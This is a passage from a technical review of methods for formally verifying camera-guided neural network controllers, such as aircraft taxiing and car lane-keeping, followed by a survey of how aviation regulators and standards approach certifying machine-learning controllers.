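Seshia and colleagues note that many theoretical guarantees about learned models assume that inputs in operation come from the same distribution as the training data. Rain, snow and a low sun break this assumption for many frames at once, and a dirty lens can break it for a whole journey. Collecting more photographs helps, but there are many combinations of conditions to cover. Ten levels each of rain, cloud, sun height, surface wetness and lens dirt give 100,000 combinations for every position of the aircraft.

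A person can also alter the scene on purpose. A painted patch that fills 20 by 20 pixels covers 0.8 percent of a 224 by 224 image, but it can change those pixels from dark to bright, so a proof for small ε does not apply to it. The patch stays in view from frame to frame. Its maker can search for the pattern that misleads the network most, so the failure rate on ordinary photographs is not an upper bound on how often the attack succeeds.

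Driving tests show failures outside familiar conditions. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) ran an existing driving model, TF++, in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. On the simulator's official training routes, in one town, the model hit other vehicles 1.21 times per kilometre and pedestrians 0.03 times. On the validation routes, in another town, the rates rose to 1.63 and 0.20. The roads and traffic in the second town were new as well as the images, so the comparison doesn't isolate perception. Even the collision rates on the training routes are far too high for a safety-critical system.

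Performance can also collapse suddenly as conditions get worse, so tests in mild conditions may give no warning. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), several camera disturbances produced a successful run at one severity and failures at every higher severity tested. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports a similar jump in an open-loop test, where the planned path does not affect the next image. One model's planned positions over the next three seconds were off by an average of 0.39 metres in clear images, 0.41 in slight darkness and 0.42 in moderate darkness, but 0.88 in severe darkness. The collision rate of its planned paths rose from 0.14 to 0.32 percent. In moderate rain, the average error was 0.39 metres, the same as in clear images.

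One remedy is to let the network adapt to the new conditions while it drives. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) measures how much of the lost planning performance this recovers.

| Condition | Added path error removed | Added collisions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Severe fog, average of six models | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Changed brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |

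At least two-thirds of the added collisions remained in every condition. Adaptation also changes the network's parameters, which voids any proof about the original.

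## Methods for checking image-based controllers

Nobody can give a verifier a description of every real runway image, so researchers replace the camera, or the camera and the perception network together, with something simpler that they can describe. Many of them test their methods on TaxiNet, a network that guides a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. It estimates the aircraft's offset p from the centreline in metres and its heading error θ in degrees. In one widely used version, a simple rule then sets the steering angle in degrees:

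φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft 2 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead steers back toward the line by 1.5 degrees. The rule also determines how accurate the estimates need to be. If TaxiNet's heading estimate is always off by 1 degree, the two terms cancel at an offset of 0.6 metres, and the aircraft settles there. A constant error of 17 degrees would put it at the edge of the runway, 10 metres from the centreline.

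### Replacing the camera with a learned generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to produce the images that TaxiNet would receive. In this type of network, a generator makes images and a second network learns to tell them from the training images. The generator learns to make images that the second network misclassifies as training images.

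The generator takes four numbers: the offset, the heading error and two latent inputs that represent everything else that changes the picture, such as whether a painted centreline dash is in view. It outputs a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 values. The 10,000 training images came from the X-Plane flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of runway.

Joining the generator to TaxiNet gives a single function of four numbers, which a verifier can analyze. The researchers divided the offsets and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the lowest and highest steering angle in each cell over all latent inputs. They used these angles to determine which cells the aircraft could enter next. A starting cell is safe if no sequence of these moves leads off the runway.

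The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting offset within its limits if the heading error is reasonably small. The proof does not cover starts near the edge with the nose pointing outward, probably because the aircraft has no time to turn. For starting headings within 10 degrees of straight ahead, the computed set of possible states shrinks to a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and then stops changing, so this result holds indefinitely. The latent inputs may take any allowed value at every step, so the proof also covers misreadings that persist across images, provided the generator can produce the images that cause them.

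To estimate which images the generator misses, the researchers computed the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from white to black, or to all 128 pixels changing by about 9 percent of the brightness range. The measure helps compare generators, and it confirmed that one of them left out large parts of the centreline dashes. But it does not limit how much TaxiNet's estimate can change over that distance, so the proof does not cover even the training images. To cover them, engineers would also have to verify a small box of pixel changes around every generated image, which the researchers leave for future work.

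They also narrowed the latent inputs from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced flawed images near the limits. This removes 36 percent of the latent range by area, although they report little effect on the distances. The distance measure does not address the larger gap between X-Plane and a real airport.

The joined network is the taxiing benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, where α,β-CROWN proved 59 of 60 properties. Ladner and colleagues describe the benchmark as testing whether the network's output stays close to a piecewise linear approximation. The 59 proofs therefore do not by themselves show that the aircraft stays on the runway.

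Later work makes the method less conservative and extends it to larger images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) bounds the generator, controller and plant together over one or two steps. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, the two-step version proved the taxiing aircraft safe at three seconds, while the original method and the one-step version failed. The paper also covers a braking system and uses colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026) compares its image model with images held out from training, a fairer test than using the training images. It covers taxiing and emergency braking but runs verification only on braking, which it describes as the benchmark that remains open.

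### Writing the camera as geometry

If the scene is simple enough, engineers can calculate the camera image instead of training a model to generate it. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for an aircraft landing on a runway 40 metres wide and 3,000 metres long. The image shows only the runway's two long edges, and each pixel is 1 if an edge crosses it and 0 otherwise.

In an ideal pinhole camera, a point at sideways distance X and forward distance Z appears at a position proportional to X/Z. A ReLU network cannot compute this division exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway edges appear in the image. They still have to determine which pixels each edge crosses, which comes down to checking whether pairs of numbers have the same sign. ReLUs can do that exactly, because a and b have the same sign when

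|a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0.

The resulting network has hand-set weights and produces the same image as the ideal camera. For each runway edge, it needs 68 neurons per pixel, or 17,408 for an image of 16 by 16 pixels. It is joined to a landing controller that has two layers of 128 neurons and sets the aircraft's pitch rate.

The verification divides the state space into 4,096 cubes. A first program calculates that the aircraft cannot reach an unsafe region if the command anywhere in a cube stays within 1.1 radians per second of the command at the cube's centre. A network verifier then checks that the controller stays within that margin, which took an average of 76 seconds per cube.

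Santa Cruz and Shoukry conclude that the controller is safe, but the result is narrow. The margin allows the pitch rate to differ by 63 degrees per second, the check covers 20 0.1-second steps, and the specification excludes only one region of the approach. They report times for 100 random cubes and for the first 500. Checking all 4,096 cubes would take about three and a half days.

The camera network is built from geometry, so it matches the ideal camera exactly, which is an advantage over a learned generator. However, its images contain no noise, shadows, tyre marks or fog. A real aircraft would need another program to extract the runway edges from a photograph, and the proof would then depend on that program. Estornell and colleagues also map states to images through geometry, but they allow for uncertainty in the images and compute guaranteed reachable sets for several benchmark control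 tasks.

### Working backwards from the controller

Engineers can also check the controller without a model of the image. They first calculate which estimation errors the controller can tolerate, then test whether the perception network stays within them. The set of permitted estimates is called a perception contract.

The contract depends heavily on which requirement the engineers choose. In the running example, the command is u = −0.5·(x + error). If the only requirement is that x stays between −10 and 10, the controller can tolerate an error of up to 20 − |x|, which is 12 at x = 8. If the distance from the target must never grow, the limit is |x|, which is 8 at x = 8 but only 0.1 at x = 0.1.

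Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, applied this to a simulated electric car that finds its lane with a network called LaneNet. They divided the car's possible offsets and headings into between 40 and 160 cells and did the following in each:

- fit a linear formula to at least 300 simulated images to find the network's typical estimate, including any bias
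- compute how far an estimate can be from the typical one before the tracking error could grow
- use CBMC, a program that checks C code, to verify the controller for every estimate within that distance
- count how many estimates from a separate set of test images fall within it.

In several cells of the finest division, more than 90 percent of the estimates met the contract. Hardly any did near the lane centre, where the tolerance shrinks to zero, as in the example. Hsieh and colleagues argue that this matters little because the car is already where it should be. That is reasonable, but a requirement to stay within a small distance of the centre would fit the task better. The contract also failed in a diagonal band of states where the offset and heading error nearly cancel in the steering rule, which Hsieh and colleagues also attribute to the requirement.

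The proof holds only if every estimate meets the contract, so a rate of 90 percent is far too low. Even if 300 test images from one cell all met the contract, engineers could claim with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 1 percent of such images would violate it. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against treating the percentage of estimates that meet the contract as the probability that the car is safe, since nobody knows how the test images relate to those on real roads.

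The method treats the network as a black box, so it works at any image size. LaneNet takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, about 3,000 times as many values as the TaxiNet images above. A simulated robot that drives between rows of corn showed almost the same pattern of good and bad cells. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies contracts to automated landing, and *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022) applies them to drones that keep formation using downward-facing cameras.

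*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a contract in reverse while the car drives. A learned model takes the network's estimate and returns the set of states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous state in that set. If the network estimates that another car is 20 metres ahead and the true distance could be anything from 12 to 22 metres, the controller brakes as if the car were 12 metres away.

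In simulation, this correction prevented a safety violation in 33 of 45 previously unsafe cruise-control scenarios and lengthened the corrected drives by an average of 2.8 percent. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the true state lay outside the set the model returned. The correction therefore fails when the learned model is wrong about the perception errors, which is most likely in conditions missing from its training data.

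### Turning perception into a table of probabilities

A perception network that is occasionally wrong may still be safe enough, because its mistake is often corrected with the next image. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) calculate the probability that an aircraft guided by TaxiNet leaves the runway. They divide TaxiNet's offsets and headings into classes and use 11,108 test images to count how often the network reports each class when another is correct. A program then computes the probability, using the resulting table in place of the camera and the network.

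Suppose the aircraft can be at the centre of the runway, to one side of it or off the runway. At the centre, the network misreads 2 percent of images, and each misreading moves the aircraft to one side. From the side, the controller returns the aircraft to the centre after 90 percent of images and steers it off the runway after the other 10 percent. Starting from the centre, the probability of leaving the runway within 100 images is about 18 percent.

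This calculation assumes that misreadings in successive images are independent. If whatever caused the first misreading, such as a tyre mark, always causes another in the next image, a single misreading is enough to take the aircraft off the runway, and the probability of leaving the runway rises to about 86 percent. A table built from unrelated test images would be the same whether or not misreadings were linked in this way.

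The table also omits rare errors. If a particular mistake never appears in 500 test images from one position, the table lists its probability as zero, although the true rate could be as high as 0.6 percent.

Lighting is a common reason for consecutive errors. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore builds separate tables for bright and dark conditions. Suppose the network misreads 1 percent of bright images and 20 percent of dark ones, and half of all runs are in the dark. The chance that it misreads two given consecutive images averages 2 percent, but a single pooled table would give 1.1 percent.

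For a taxi run in bright light throughout, the paper reports worst-case error probabilities of 3.0, 9.9 and 21.5 percent under three assumptions about where the aircraft starts. It describes the error probability for this case as low, which is true compared with what one would expect in the dark. But even 3.0 percent is about one failure in 33 runs, which an airline could not accept.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a check on whether the guarantee still holds in the environment where the system will operate. This is sensible because the table describes only the conditions of the test images. The paper's model still draws the surroundings at random at each step, so the problem of persistent errors remains.

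### Bounding the error from data

If engineers can bound the estimation error, they can use ordinary control proofs. One way to bound it is to assume that it changes smoothly with the aircraft's position. Dean, Matni, Recht and Ye did this in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2020).

Suppose tests show errors of at most 0.1 metres at positions half a metre apart, and the error changes by at most 0.4 metres for each metre the aircraft moves. Every position in between is within 0.25 metres of a tested one, so the error there is at most 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2 metres. The running example would then converge to within 0.2 of its target.

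This argument does not assume that successive errors are independent, but it does require the figure of 0.4 to hold everywhere, and engineers can only estimate that figure from images. Rain or a shadow entering the picture can suddenly change the estimate even if the aircraft does not move. Miao and colleagues also point out that Dean and colleagues simplified the vehicle model to a linear one.

Dean and others later combined error bounds with barrier functions. The filter has to choose a command that is safe for every state consistent with the estimate. Suppose x must stay between −1 and 1, and each step may use at most half of the remaining margin on either side. If the estimate x̂ can be wrong by e, the command must satisfy

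−0.5(1 + x̂ − e) ≤ u ≤ 0.5(1 − x̂ − e).

With e = 0.2 and x̂ = 0, the filter allows any command between −0.4 and 0.4. If poor perception raises e above 1, no command satisfies both limits.

Conformal prediction, which engineers also use to set alarm thresholds, can bound the error without assuming smoothness. Engineers can take the largest error found in 999 complete taxi runs as the bound, and the next comparable run then has at most a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding it.

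A bound taken from 999 single images would be much weaker. A one-minute run at ten images a second contains 600 images, so the bound could fail in up to 60 percent of such runs and still meet the guarantee. If engineers retune the controller to suit the new bound, the aircraft may visit different positions, so the engineers have to collect the runs again.

### Allowing the worst error at every moment

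Given an error bound, reachability analysis can find the states from which the controller is safe. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compute a safety value V for every point on a grid of states. For taxiing, V is the smallest distance to the runway edge that the aircraft will reach if the worst permitted error occurs at every moment. In discrete steps, it satisfies

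V(x, t) = the smaller of (distance to the edge at x) and (lowest V(next state, t + 1) over all permitted errors).

The program starts at the end of the time horizon and works backwards. If V is positive at the starting state, no sequence of permitted errors can push the aircraft off the runway in that time.

The researchers used the steering rule given above and set the error bounds to cover a chosen share of TaxiNet's errors on simulated test images. For an aircraft starting on the centreline, they proved safety for 20 seconds with bounds covering up to 99.68 percent of those errors. Each calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor.

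The same controller failed the check when the bounds covered 99.7 percent of test errors. Under the steering rule, a constant error must shift the aircraft by about 10 metres to push it off the runway, so these bounds, and TaxiNet's rarest errors, must be very large. The proof assumes that no error exceeds the bounds during the run, although about one test error in 300 does. But it also allows the worst permitted error to persist for the full 20 seconds, which is much more severe than a single bad image. The coverage figure is therefore not the probability of a safe run.

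The analysis also helps improve the controller. Lin and colleagues searched over the two gains in the steering rule and found settings that stay safe at 99.7 percent coverage. The aircraft overcorrected when its position estimate was wrong if the gain on the offset was too high, and it drifted from the centreline while it was aligned according to its estimates if the gain on the heading was too high.

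Their second case is a lunar rover that navigates in the dark. Its position error grows by 0.1 metres a second until it turns on its headlights. Random testing with 10,000 runs from each grid state missed many unsafe states that their analysis found. They then used the results to switch the headlights on only when safety required it. They also analysed a neural controller, using α,β-CROWN to bound its commands. In a simplified version of the task, the set of states that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs.

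The rover study assumes a rate of error growth rather than deriving it from images. The method also needs a grid over all the state variables, which limits it to plants with few variables.

### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the methods by what they verify and what they leave to assumption.

| Method | What the proof covers | Guarantee | Main assumption | Largest case described here |
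|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned generator | generator, network and plant | safe for every generated image, in some cases without a time limit | the generator can produce every image that matters | colour images of 32 by 32 pixels |
| Geometric camera | ideal camera, network and plant | safe for a fixed number of steps | real images match the ideal geometry | landing with black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels |
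| Perception contract | controller code and plant | safe while every estimate meets the contract | the network always meets the contract | lane keeping with colour images of 512 by 256 pixels |
| Error table | table, controller and plant | a probability of failure | errors occur at the measured rates, independently of earlier images | TaxiNet, with 11,108 test images |
| Error bound with reachability | controller and plant | safe for a fixed time under the worst permitted errors | no error exceeds the bound | TaxiNet, with 99.68 percent of test errors covered |

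The image sizes are not directly comparable because the first two methods analyse the perception network itself, while the other three use only its outputs. Those three can therefore handle a large network, but they do not prove anything about it.

Supporters of these methods argue that a conditional guarantee shows designers where to put their effort. Lin and colleagues' search over steering gains is good evidence for this, because it produced a controller that tolerates larger errors. Hsieh and colleagues' maps show the positions where LaneNet is least reliable, which could help engineers decide where to collect more images or forbid automatic driving.

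Critics object that these methods move the unproved part of the argument into the image model. Santa Cruz and Shoukry say this of learned generators and of abstractions like Hsieh and colleagues', because researchers test these image models only on samples. Their own camera model has the same weakness, since they did not establish that real landing images match it. The objection is correct for every method in the table, and a tighter proof for the rest of the system does not answer it.

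Error bounds and contracts are more promising than image generators for verifying real vehicles, because their remaining assumptions are much easier to test. Engineers can check an error bound or a contract by taxiing a real aircraft in rain and at dusk and comparing the network's estimates with measurements from an accurate satellite positioning system. This gives an error in metres or degrees, which the control proof can use directly. To check a generator, they would have to show that real images are close to generated ones, using a distance measure that may have little to do with the steering command.

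The controllers described here still have to be tested in the real world. Sydney Katz and Lin used TaxiNet images from the X-Plane flight simulator, and Hsieh and Miao tested their cars in driving simulators. Real-world tests would also provide only limited statistical evidence. Even 3,000 taxi runs without a contract violation would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about one run in 1,000 violates the contract, and only for the airports and weather in the sample.

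## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

An aviation authority has to approve a neural network controller before an airliner can carry passengers with it on board. In September 2026, neither the European nor the US authority had finished its rules for approving one. Standards written for ordinary software still apply, and authorities add special conditions for individual projects.

### How airborne software gets approved

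*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the standards that European rules for large aeroplanes refer to. ARP4754A covers the development of aircraft systems, ARP4761 their safety assessment, DO-178C the software and DO-254 the electronic hardware. Engineers first work out what would happen if a function failed. The severity of the effects determines how rare the failure must be and how much evidence the software needs. DO-178C expresses the amount of evidence as a level from A to E.

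| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest rate per flight hour | Code that the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| B | hazardous | 1 in 10 million | every outcome of every decision |
| C | major | 1 in 100,000 | every statement |
| D | minor | no calculation required | no set amount |
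| E | none | none | DO-178C does not apply |

The one-in-a-billion target means that a given catastrophic failure should probably never happen to any aircraft of that type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, flies a total of 90 million hours. At the target rate, the chance of at least one such failure in that time is about 9 percent.

Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate that low, and DO-178C does not require developers to do so. Developers instead meet a list of objectives, 71 at Level A and 26 at Level D, and the authority accepts software that meets them for a function with that target. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the objectives, and confidence in them comes from decades of experience with human-written software.

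For those programs, developers refine each requirement until it is detailed enough to code from. For the controller u = −0.5x, the last step might be "multiply the distance by −0.5". Developers cannot refine a requirement into a neural network's weights in this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) attributes this to the scale and opacity of the models and the randomness of training. Two training runs with different random starting weights can produce different networks that both meet the requirement, so developers cannot trace a particular weight's value to the requirement.

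This gap matters less at Level D, where developers do not have to check the code against detailed requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a machine-learning workflow can meet all the Level D objectives. A verified backup can also lower the level that a network needs. Under ARP4754A, a part can drop by up to two levels if the accident could happen only when an independent part, developed to the full level, also failed. In a function whose failure would be catastrophic, the network would still need at least Level C, one level above what Dmitriev and colleagues analysed.

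### Jacklin's gaps

In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) reviewed 25 kinds of evidence called for by DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. Six were harder to produce for a controller that learns: the performance requirements, the software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the overall certification plan and the development records.

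The six did not include traceability, the main issue in the debate about trained networks. A learning law is a few lines of ordinary code, so developers can trace each line to a requirement, though they cannot trace the weights it produces.

The requirements are difficult to write because engineers normally specify how much extra gain or delay a loop must tolerate, but an adaptive controller changes its own gains, so a margin measured at one moment may not hold a minute later. Test cases are difficult because DO-178B calls for developers to define them before writing any code, while engineers usually find workable learning rates by trial and error in simulation and keep few records of what failed. Redundancy is also difficult because DO-178B favours two dissimilar programs that check each other, but two learning controllers can disagree while converging to the same final state.

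Jacklin also doubted that Lyapunov proofs would ever satisfy a certification authority. His reasons were that they depend on a plant model that damage can invalidate, that few officials can follow them, and that they do not show how fast the controller learns. The last objection is too broad, since the proof for leakage gives a rate, although that rate was extremely slow at the settings used in the outdoor transformer flight.

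Some developers argued that existing methods could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin replied that anyone can write the required documents, but that the standard provides no way to measure whether they are adequate and that there was no earlier approval to compare them with.

| Missing in 2008 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Process guide for certifying learning software | drafts exist, mainly for networks that stay fixed |
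| Agreed measures of acceptable performance | still missing |
| Simulations that search for instability | available, through falsification and adaptive stress testing |
| Proof that learning is correct and fast enough | partial, under assumptions that damage can break |
| Monitors for use in flight | ASTM F3269 sets out an architecture, but monitors of the learning itself remain research tools |
| Redundancy between learning controllers | still missing, though a simpler verified backup avoids the problem |
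| An approved example | none in EASA's 2026 accounts of its work |

DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011 but did not close the gaps specific to learning, although Jacklin (2006) had suggested in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that the revision might address adaptive systems.

### Europe's draft rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working toward rules for machine learning since before 2021. That year, according to Aviation Today (2021), it proposed "learning assurance", which shifts attention from the code to the training data and the learning process.

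EASA published its first rule proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Its detailed specifications respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA (2026) sorts applications by how much authority the AI has. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI acts automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from the A to E scale, which measures the damage a failure could do.

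The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* adds that the proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, for later. It therefore seems to cover a network that imitates a model predictive controller under a pilot's supervision, but not the same network trained by reinforcement learning.

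The consultation closed in March 2026. Six months later, EASA had still not published its responses to the comments (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal, originally planned for 2026, will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Until both steps are complete, manufacturers cannot know exactly what evidence the final rules will require.

On 3 June 2026 EASA also released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 automation. A concept paper indicates what EASA is likely to ask for, but it is not binding.

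EASA wants to know how developers collected, selected and labelled their data, and whether the data represents the conditions of use. Developers declare those conditions in an operational design domain, which lists, for instance, the permitted ranges of speed, altitude and visibility. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this domain also guides which data they collect.

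Developers then have to show that the evidence leaves no gaps inside the domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA suggests dividing the domain into small cells and checking the data and the model's stability in each. Five quantities with ten bands each produce 100,000 cells, and ten quantities produce ten billion, so developers of complex systems will need a way to rule out or merge most of them.

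mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the concept paper's opening chapters, says that EASA treats the declared domain as a proxy for traceability. Developers who cannot trace an output to a requirement can at least show that it occurred under conditions they had planned for. This is a much weaker kind of evidence, because a network can give a wrong command in the middle of its domain.

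According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA's objectives also include a formal specification to verify the model against, evidence of robustness in rare conditions, and generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound is a statistical limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. It usually applies to the average error, but the control proofs for camera-guided aircraft need a limit on the largest error.

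Once a system is in service, EASA expects its operators to detect declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour. According to mefby, an independent system could take over this monitoring from a person at Level 3. This resembles runtime assurance, and engineers would have to verify the monitoring system just as carefully.

mefby also describes a proposal to lower the required assurance level by one step when a system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The idea is reasonable, since refusing a system that prevents accidents also costs lives. But the benefit is difficult to measure when accidents are rare. EASA would let developers gather data in "shadow operations". If the system runs there without controlling anything, the data will have the same limitation as those from the learning F-15's 2003 flights.

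### The US roadmap and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance in 2024. The roadmap favours introducing AI gradually, starting with low-risk uses, and relies on existing aviation rules and industry standards where possible. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It is a plan for developing guidance, so it does not give applicants detailed objectives for data, operating conditions or formal methods.

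*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report in the US Department of Transportation's research library, evaluates verification methods for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. It covers research done between 2021 and 2024 and does not create an approval route. The report describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems, and Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the FAA's guidance as still in development.

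Both authorities have taken part in developing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International began the work in 2019. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) projected a first public version in the second quarter of 2025. The committee instead released a draft for comment in August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) moved the publication target to June 2026. EASA's September 2026 list of recent work does not mention the standard, so it is unclear whether the committee met that target.

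The draft describes a W-shaped process made up of two V-shaped cycles. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) explains that developers design and validate the model in the first cycle, then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it there in the second. The second cycle can catch errors from compression and rounding. The draft relies on DO-178C for conventional code and DO-254 for conventional electronics.

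The joint standard probably matters more to manufacturers than the roadmap, because the committee expects authorities to accept it as a means of showing compliance. The standard is less useful for adaptive controllers, because the W-shaped process ends by verifying a particular model on particular hardware, and a controller that learns in flight changes that model as soon as it starts learning.

### Networks that learn after approval

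An approval normally applies to one version of the software. Every aircraft of the type carries that version, and the manufacturer has to assess any change before installing it. A frozen network fits this system because its weights are part of the version. If the network keeps learning in service, two aircraft that leave the factory identical may respond differently a month later. At 80 updates a second, the F-15's learning law could change the weights 288,000 times in an hour.

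The other evidence is also harder to provide. Nobody can check in advance whether data from future flights will be representative. Declaring an operating domain also helps little if the purpose of learning is to handle unforeseen damage. The UK's Military Aviation Authority therefore recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed in service (MAA, 2025).

Advocates of adaptive control can reply that the weights are ordinary variables and only the learning law is software. Certified navigation systems already update their internal estimates continuously, and nobody treats each update as a design change. Jacklin adds in slides from 2006 that most adaptive controllers are deterministic, so the same starting weights and measurements always produce the same commands, and only the environment they learn from varies.

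This argument resolves a legal objection but not the safety problem. Engineers can usually say how far a navigation estimate may drift and what happens if it does. To treat a network's weights the same way, they would have to show that the aircraft is safe for every combination of weights that learning can reach, and for the changes between them. Existing proofs do this only under narrow assumptions.

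In June, EASA announced additions to its concept paper that include reinforcement learning but not learning in service. Adding reinforcement learning does not settle whether a controller may keep learning in service, because a controller can learn by trial and error in a simulator and then stay fixed for its whole service life.

### Approving changes in advance

Since December 2022, US medical-device law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without applying again.

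For a drug pump, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the network on data from more hospitals. For each new version, the manufacturer would have to prove again that the network stays within the dosing limits and show that it performs at least as well on a fixed set of test patients. A version for children would need a new application if the plan covered only adults.

Aviation could adopt such a plan for networks that manufacturers retrain on the ground. Military Aerospace reports that this retraining still raises certification questions. Methods for checking the network already exist for some controllers, so a plan could, for instance, require engineers to rerun VerSAILLE's check for every release.

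A controller that learns in flight leaves no time for a check between versions, so regulators would have to approve a plan that covers a whole range of weights in advance. For example, the one-number plant with a delay of a tenth of a second is stable at any fixed gain up to about 15.7. Engineers might seek approval for every gain between 2 and 10 and use projection to keep the gain in that range. In general, a loop that is stable at each fixed gain can still become unstable while the gain changes, so the application would also need a stability proof that covers the learning law.

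Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider defined them at the initial assessment. But the Act applies to aircraft only through aviation rules, and EASA's November proposal does not address the part of the Act that contains this provision.

### Road vehicles and industrial machinery

Two international documents address similar questions outside aviation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the existing safety standards for road vehicles to AI. Manufacturers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, justify their data, build a structured safety argument and monitor the system after release. ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers AI in safety functions generally, including those of industrial machinery. It separates AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs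 additional measures, and AI for which no adequate measures are known. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Neither document makes formal proof a general condition for using a neural network.

### What authorities have approved or are reviewing

EASA has not finished its rules for AI, but it says it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that existing rules do not cover. These papers opened the way for safety-related systems that support pilots and air traffic controllers.

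One such project is a system that detects other aircraft. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that the head of EASA's AI programme said the system might be certified early in 2026. EASA's September paper does not report that this happened, and CAPA does not give the system's assurance level. At its conference that month, EASA also showcased a cockpit program that helps crews compare options but leaves every decision to the pilot. The demonstration does not mean that EASA has approved the program.

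These functions give people information, which makes them much easier to approve than a network that moves control surfaces. A pilot can check a traffic warning by looking out of the window but has no time to check 80 steering corrections a second. The networks in this account that have controlled full-size aircraft flew on research aircraft, NASA's F-15 and the X-62A, with a pilot ready to take over. The ACAS Xu networks, which verifiers have analysed more than any others, came from an early prototype.

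Jacklin suggested that an adaptive controller might start at a lower assurance level if the pilot had to switch it on. The precedent was a Garmin autopilot, certified as a pilot's tool, with a wings-level button that could recover an aircraft from 75 degrees of roll. That autopilot did not learn, however, and the approach would be less suitable for sudden damage, when the pilot may have only seconds to press the button.

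Medical regulation has gone further in allowing controllers to adapt in service. In 2023 the FDA cleared the iLet, an insulin pump system that starts from the patient's body weight and then adjusts its dosing to that patient. The clearance shows that a regulator can accept a controller that learns in service, but the iLet's controller is not a neural network, so the clearance does not settle how to assess a network's weights.

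### Whether to require formal proof

Supporters of mandatory proof base their case on the limits of testing. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that statistical tests alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, and points to the use of Reluplex on ACAS Xu as the start of an alternative. On a related point, Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable.

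Under current practice, proof is one option among several. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis but does not require them to. mefby describes EASA's aim in the concept paper as bounding and managing uncertainty, since nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system. Jacklin expected high-fidelity simulation to carry more weight than Lyapunov analysis, partly because officials can understand simulation.

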